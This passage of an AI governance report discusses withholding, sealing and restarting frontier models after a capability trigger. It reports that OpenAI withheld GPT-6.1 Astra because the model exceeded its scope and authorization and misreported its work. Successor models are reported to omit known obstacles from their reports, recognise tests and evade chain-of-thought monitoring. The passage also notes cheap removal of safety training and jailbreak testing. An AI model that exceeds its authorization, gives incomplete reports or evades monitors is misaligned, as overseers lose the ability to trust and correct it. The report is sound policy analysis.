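Neither company is known to have deleted a model that it held back over safety. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). OpenAI's on-the-record statement was milder than press reports, which emphasised the model's deception. Jain, the head of safety systems, cited shortcomings in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how the model reported its work to users. Jain added that the model had become less "lazy", or less likely to give up on a task, and that it was hard to keep a model persistent without letting it exceed its limits.

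The decision protected customers, but ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reports that the year's incidents with rogue agents came largely from OpenAI's internal evaluations, and that the company did not disclose whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally. If A made the same decision, it would withhold the day-60 model from the public while its own staff and agents continued to use it.

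OpenAI also kept the base model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company would look for the root cause, use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, and then build future generations of GPT-6 on the base model. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already asked a state court to bar OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight.

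Fifty days later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It probably shares GPT-6.1's base, but the published accounts don't establish whether it descends from GPT-6.1 itself. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card, its safety report on the model, which describes a related fault. GPT-6.2 Astra and its lighter companion, Sol, leave known obstacles out of their reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did. GPT-6.2 Astra also shows more signs of recognising tests and is better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some of them. On most other alignment tests, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. Because OpenAI compares them with GPT-6 Astra rather than GPT-6.1, readers can't tell how much of GPT-6.1's fault the new training removed.

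The episode is a fair argument for reusing a base model when later training introduced the problem behaviour, but it is a poor guide for A, whose model set off the halt because of its capabilities. Further training can teach A's model to refuse requests, but anyone who removed the refusals could probably still use those capabilities.

OpenAI has also released models with their most dangerous functions restricted. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), only a small group of trusted testers would get GPT-6 Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities, while paying ChatGPT users and developers would get the rest of the model within days of the first organisations getting access. OpenAI therefore responded to a Critical rating by restricting access rather than withholding the model.

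Such restrictions can hinder legitimate users without reliably stopping people determined to get around them, as with GPT-6.2. In an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI responded with stricter default limits, which it concedes block some legitimate security research and make the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work. OpenAI also reported that the new models resisted attempts to bypass their rules less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, and it adjusted their refusals as a result.

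OpenAI took other precautions before widening its own staff's use of GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex, its coding tool. It evaluated the model's behaviour, strengthened the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that watches the models' tasks and can stop them. Those are sensible conditions for internal use. But OpenAI also rates the model High for AI self-improvement, its ability to help build better AI systems, and a company would turn that ability into stronger successors by using the model internally. A halt that permitted internal use would therefore achieve little unless it barred using the model for AI research.

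Anthropic offers Claude Mythos only to approved organisations, according to ITPro. In June a single system card covered Mythos 5 and the publicly available Claude Fable 5, which has different safeguards. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give well-resourced attackers significant help, but that it had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Restricting access lets defenders such as security teams use the model first, and the company can cut off a customer that abuses it. The arrangement still depends on how well Anthropic vets those organisations and protects their accounts. Outsiders learned how long Anthropic had held Mythos back, and what the delay cost the company, mainly from a post Amodei wrote on X in October, months after the delay had ended.

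In all these cases the owner decided who could use the model. Amodei's outline for a law would give some of that power to regulators, who could block a model's release, further training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable, Diario TI reports. A regulator that used all three powers would have left A able only to store the day-60 checkpoint. The regulator would still need rules on who guards the weights and who may study them.

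### Copies, later versions and models trained on outputs

Restricting one model does little if another has the same ability. GPT-6.2 Sol costs developers a quarter as much as GPT-6.2 Astra and managed to run code of its choice in 50.5% of attempts on the same browser test, only three percentage points below Astra. If OpenAI had restricted Astra alone, customers could have had nearly the same hacking ability for less money. It placed both models at the Critical level. The system card also reports stronger protection against unauthorised distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers.

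Safety test results for one version of a model do not carry over to the next. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, collect evidence on how easily people can undo safety training once they have a model's weights. One team removed it from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing, and another needed only about a hundred examples. Researchers have also removed safeguards through a company's own fine-tuning service, but the company can detect that and cut off access. Toh and Jain would therefore keep frontier weights off the internet and have public bodies decide who gets access, so that operators could still monitor, limit or withdraw a model after release. Nobody has tried their scheme, and they don't claim it would eliminate misuse.

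The same reasoning applies to A's models. The coding agent may be safe although the day-60 checkpoint failed, or it may have picked up the capability in its own post-training, so someone has to test it separately. Dates help to show what else may be affected. If A's testers trace the capability to day 45, the day-40 model that D queried did not have it, and D's product probably doesn't either. A dataset that A's model wrote on day 50 is more worrying, because A could use the data in its other large run.

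To find all of these, the administrators need a register of checkpoints, descendants and datasets, with a digital fingerprint for each file. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the file's contents. Administrators can use it to prove that a sealed copy is intact, but not to find hidden copies, because changing a single number in the weights changes the code.

### A clause for day 60

For a model that has met the trigger but is still below the dangerous level, a rule could give A, D and the administrators these duties:

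1. *Register.* Within 24 hours, A lists every checkpoint saved since the last clean test, every model built from one of them or from the version that passed it, and every dataset or outside product that used their answers. An A executive signs the list under penalty of perjury.
2. *Reduce the copies.* Testers first find the day on which the capability appeared. A then keeps the last checkpoint without it, the first with it and the newest, which here means days 44, 45 and 60. It deletes the other 18 daily checkpoints and all spare copies, but keeps the training records.
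3. *Seal the rest.* A stores the three checkpoints encrypted on an isolated cluster. Decrypting them takes two of the three keys held by A, the national institute and an independent evaluator.
4. *Permit only the investigation.* Approved researchers may study how the capability arose, test safeguards against it and write tests for other developers. They work on site, the institute logs every session, and nobody may train another model on the results. B and C receive the tests but not the method.
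5. *Bar all other use.* A may not release the model, use it for internal work or let it help with AI research. No government may use it in operations.
6. *Test the descendants.* The coding agent and D's product stop until testers have examined them for the capability. Those that pass go back to their owners, and those that fail follow the rules for the sealed checkpoints.
7. *Delete as a last resort.* If inspectors find that the cluster could not withstand a serious attempt at theft, A has seven days to move the weights to a site they approve. Otherwise A deletes the weights while inspectors watch, and the monitoring continues.
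8. *Escalate if necessary.* If testers conclude that the model is already dangerous, or that a modest amount of further training would make it so, the administrators monitor everything A runs and ask other governments to look for copies on small clusters.
9. *Review.* The administrators reconsider these restrictions every 90 days. They return the keys to A at once if the trigger turns out to have been a false alarm. In any other case, A may not train further from a sealed checkpoint until it has met the conditions for restarting.

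## Restarting training after the halt

Once testers and investigators finish, B, C and eventually A will ask when they may train again. Drafters have written far less about restarting than about when to stop. Finke (2026) reports in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that some people see the lack of an agreed ending as an obstacle to any agreement.

### Finke's plan for ending a limit

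Finke starts from a cap on training compute like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft. NATO's members and China have signed, and a few states outside the agreement have much less ability to build frontier models. No signatory can switch off another's chips, so signatories stay in mostly because they fear damage to their reputations. The United States leads China by about seven months. Finke chose pessimistic assumptions about enforcement and outsiders so that the plan would not depend on luck.

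Under such an agreement, governments restart AI development by raising the cap. Finke calls anything that raises it a relaxation condition, and anything that ends the agreement for good a termination condition. None of the nine arms and environmental treaties Finke examined defines when its purpose has been met and it can end. They mostly regulate early withdrawal. The START treaty of 1991, which cut American and Soviet nuclear weapons, ran for 15 years and let either side leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other members still do not recognise its withdrawal.

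Finke grades each possible condition on accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability and precedent in earlier treaties. Accuracy means that the condition holds only if the risk has been dealt with, and sovereignty means that a government keeps a way out if it changes its mind.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
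| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions agreed later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Preparedness covers safety research and society's readiness for problems such as cyberattacks and job losses. It scores best on accuracy, the criterion Finke ranks first, ahead of sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. That ranking assumes governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Governments that fear it less would care more about keeping a way out. The medium grade for an absence of incidents looks generous, since Finke concedes that a quiet period under the cap is weak evidence about what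 would happen without it. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also stage an incident.

Finke recommends an agreement that ends after five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. The proposal is modelled on the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments promised to study damage to the ozone layer and left binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke would impose the limits at once and leave only the terms for lifting them until later, because AI advances much faster than ozone depletion.

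A signatory could also withdraw on four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around that long, and a signatory should be able to stay ahead of an outsider that starts building one. If there were no such outsider, Finke would leave the clause out.

The plan's weakness is that the cap lapses after five years, however dangerous AI still is, if the parties cannot agree on conditions or an extension. A government that wants to end the cap therefore only has to refuse to agree. The timetable also suits a standing cap better than the freeze on day 60, since B and C need an answer within weeks.

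### What would justify a restart

A fixed date is the simplest condition for restarting training, and developers can plan around it, but it is more useful for forcing a review than for ending a halt. Finke objects that developers would spend the wait preparing for a larger effort. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* adds that if compute is not growing, a pause in which nobody learns anything only prolongs the world's exposure to the current model.

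The second possibility is to restart training only after a safety result, such as Pachocki's milestone, a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. In OpenAI's November post, he expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to allow pretraining to accelerate as much as may become possible. A limit tied to his milestone could therefore hold developers back for some time.

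Someone has to decide when test results are good enough to restart training, and those results can be misleading. In an experiment Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get a protected model to give harmful output on ten test cases, and nobody found a method that worked on all ten. When anyone could try, several people found one within five days. A restart rule based on the first trial would have lifted the halt too early, so the rule should also require an open challenge. Alaga and Schuett would also require the model to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed.

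Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even when it is, and that a method is unlikely to appear soon. If he is right, a halt that requires such evidence will last for years, or officials will end it on weaker evidence than the rule required.

Proof of security is easier to obtain, because a team of professional hackers can try to steal the weights and report whether they succeeded. It shows that thieves are unlikely to get the next model, but not how that model will behave when its developer uses it. Such proof still matters a great deal to governments. Lifland and colleagues think American companies are so far from withstanding a state's hackers that China could obtain superhuman AI right after those companies build it. They suggest that slowing down while improving security could leave the United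 States with a larger lead.

Regulators could instead approve each run. Under the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, the agency reviews a new run's code in advance, and the run counts as approved if the agency does not reply within 30 days. The agency can extend the review as often as it likes, though governments may appeal against excessive delay. The 30-day deadline does not apply to runs the agency has paused.

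Lifland and colleagues propose that several outside assessors estimate the existential risk from a company's work, and that the company be allowed to continue if the estimate stays below a ceiling, such as 1% a month. They also want companies to plan for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, a particular danger after a long halt. Westover's doubts about safety cases apply to these estimates too.

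A government could also restart one kind of work at a time. Under the moratorium in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), narrow systems for biology and medicine could continue from the start, and the list of permitted activities would grow as researchers understood AI better. The paper leaves open whether one highly secure, closely monitored project could keep building general AI in the meantime.

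These conditions work best together. Everyone could be required to meet the security condition, a safety result could allow training of stronger models, and officials could approve the first few runs individually. A review date would keep the halt from continuing just because nobody had looked at it again.

### Who resumes first

B and C stopped because of news about A. If testers find that B's model lacks the capability, there is little reason to keep B from restarting. Alaga and Schuett expect other developers to want to restart before the one whose model failed. But B's methods are twice as efficient as A's, so B may reach the same capability a few weeks after resuming. The administrators would then have to stop everyone again.

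If all three companies restart together, A doesn't fall behind B and C, so it has less reason to hide a bad result. But B and C can't restart until A has investigated its own model. C's government is unlikely to wait a year for that, and all three companies would press the investigators to finish.

A shared ceiling would avoid some of these problems. B and C could train up to the level of A's frozen checkpoint as soon as testers cleared them, and nobody could go further until the restart conditions were met. A's checkpoint received 6 × 10^26 FLOP, so B would stop at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three-quarters of the way through its planned run. The ceiling would also need a capability score to cover post-training.

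When the ceiling rises, A may still need longer than the others. It could resume from the day-44 checkpoint, the last without the capability, but the capability would probably reappear a day later unless A changed the training. If A's safeguards are now good enough for a model with that capability, it can resume from day 60. Otherwise A resumes last, because its model is the one that has not met the conditions.

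A halt in one country also has a deadline set by how quickly other countries catch up. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, and they would let those developers speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. The halt would then end because of China's progress, even if nobody had shown that restarting was safe. Stein-Perlman thinks the halt could end suddenly if China stole the methods that American researchers had developed during it.

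### The jump after a halt

The first run after a long halt can combine all the chips and methods that have piled up in the meantime. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses yearly growth rates close to those behind the safety margin, fivefold for training compute and 2.8-fold for algorithms. Suppose that the halt lasts one year and that A's chips and methods improve at those rates. Then A's largest possible run grows by a factor of

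5 × 2.8 = 14.

Before the halt, A had 100,000 chips and planned a 90-day run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP. It now has the equivalent of 500,000 chips, which perform 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. With A's old methods, matching that run would take about 1.26 × 10^28 FLOP, so its effective compute is 21 times what the frozen checkpoint received. The safety margin example put the dangerous level at 10^28 FLOP, so A's first run after the halt would exceed it. Without a halt, A might have reached the same effective compute over four or five models, and testers could have examined each one.

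A stepped limit restores those stopping points. For example, each new model could have at most twice the effective compute of the last one that passed its tests.

| Step | Highest effective compute, in A's old methods | FLOP needed with the new methods | Training time on 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 4.3 × 10^26 | 9 days |
| 2 | 2.4 × 10^27 | 8.6 × 10^26 | 17 days |
| 3 | 4.8 × 10^27 | 1.7 × 10^27 | 34 days |
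| 4 | 9.6 × 10^27 | 3.4 × 10^27 | 69 days |
| No limit | 1.26 × 10^28 | 4.5 × 10^27 | 90 days |

The four steps take about eight months, including four weeks of full tests after each one. The administrators can refuse the next step whenever a test goes badly, so A might not reach the fourth.

The steps have to be measured in effective compute. If the rule allowed twice the checkpoint's raw FLOP, A's better methods would turn that doubling into a 5.6-fold jump in effective compute. The limit also has to cover post-training, since Lifland and colleagues warn that companies might spend a pause generating training data to use when it ends.

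Stepped limits become harder to enforce as unused capacity grows. At the first step, A owns enough chips to train a model with ten times the effective compute the rule allows. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* calls this an overhang and says that a larger one makes the limit easier to reach and more rewarding to exceed. This is part of why the essay prefers an adjustable slowdown to a complete stop.

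### How large the jump would be

No industry-wide halt has taken place, so the evidence on catch-up is indirect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers can put better training algorithms straight into their next pretraining run, which suggests that methods saved up during a halt would take effect at once. The AI Futures Project estimates that a company recovers nearly all of a six-week pretraining delay, which also suggests that developers would catch up, though this estimate comes from a model.

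Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* applies the AI Futures Project's figures to that group's own plan for a deal between the United States and China. The deal would pause software progress from about 2030 while the stock of chips grew roughly 100-fold by 2033. The group estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, an explosion that would have lasted a year could therefore take two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, after another 100-fold increase, the explosion could take a single day. Forethought argues that the extra speed matters little to somebody who thinks catastrophe would be almost certain without it, but a lot to somebody who would put that risk at 10%.

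The jump could also be smaller, because investors might not keep increasing their spending on chips that nobody is allowed to use for frontier training. *Meek Models* attributes only a 1.4-fold yearly gain in compute to better hardware and the rest, about 3.6-fold, to rising investment. If spending stayed level, A's largest run would grow about 4-fold (1.4 × 2.8) instead of 14-fold. But companies also buy chips to serve customers, and A could switch those to training on the day the halt ended.

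Methods might also improve more slowly during a halt. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to the transformer replacing an older network design and to a better balance between model size and training data. The benefit of both changes depends on the scale of the run, so much of the apparently steady progress in methods may come from growing compute. If so, fewer new methods would be available after a halt on large runs. The first large run could also be harder to predict, because small experiments would not show the full value of methods that help most at scale. The 88% figure relies on extrapolation and covers only pretraining.

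If a halt also restricts research and chips, fewer new methods and chips will accumulate before training restarts. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett warned of a sudden leap after a pause and argued that, to address this, the restrictions must slow capabilities research itself. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of experiment behind new methods. Some require training large models, while others need many chips at once but no complete training run. A limit on large runs alone would therefore not restrict the second kind.

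In A's case, stopping the growth in chips would cut the one-year factor from 14 to 2.8. Slowing the improvement in methods to a 1.4-fold gain while chips kept arriving would cut it to 7. Doing both would cut it to 1.4. A's first 90-day run would then have about twice the effective compute of the frozen checkpoint, which is roughly what the first step of the limit allows anyway.

Stopping the growth in chips would be expensive and would not suit every plan. Forethought leans towards starting with a fixed stock of chips and letting capabilities rise slowly through better software, because a government can add chips later but will struggle to persuade anyone to destroy them. It accepts that this may be less safe in other respects. Larger models that reason in readable text are probably easier to supervise than smaller ones whose reasoning people cannot read, and software leaks to secret projects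 more easily than chips do.

A short halt avoids most of this trouble. At 14-fold growth a year, A's largest possible run doubles in a little over three months, so a halt of two or three weeks adds less than 20% to what B or C could train afterwards. B and C could resume under the ordinary test schedule. A rule could automatically apply the stepped limit after any halt longer than three months.
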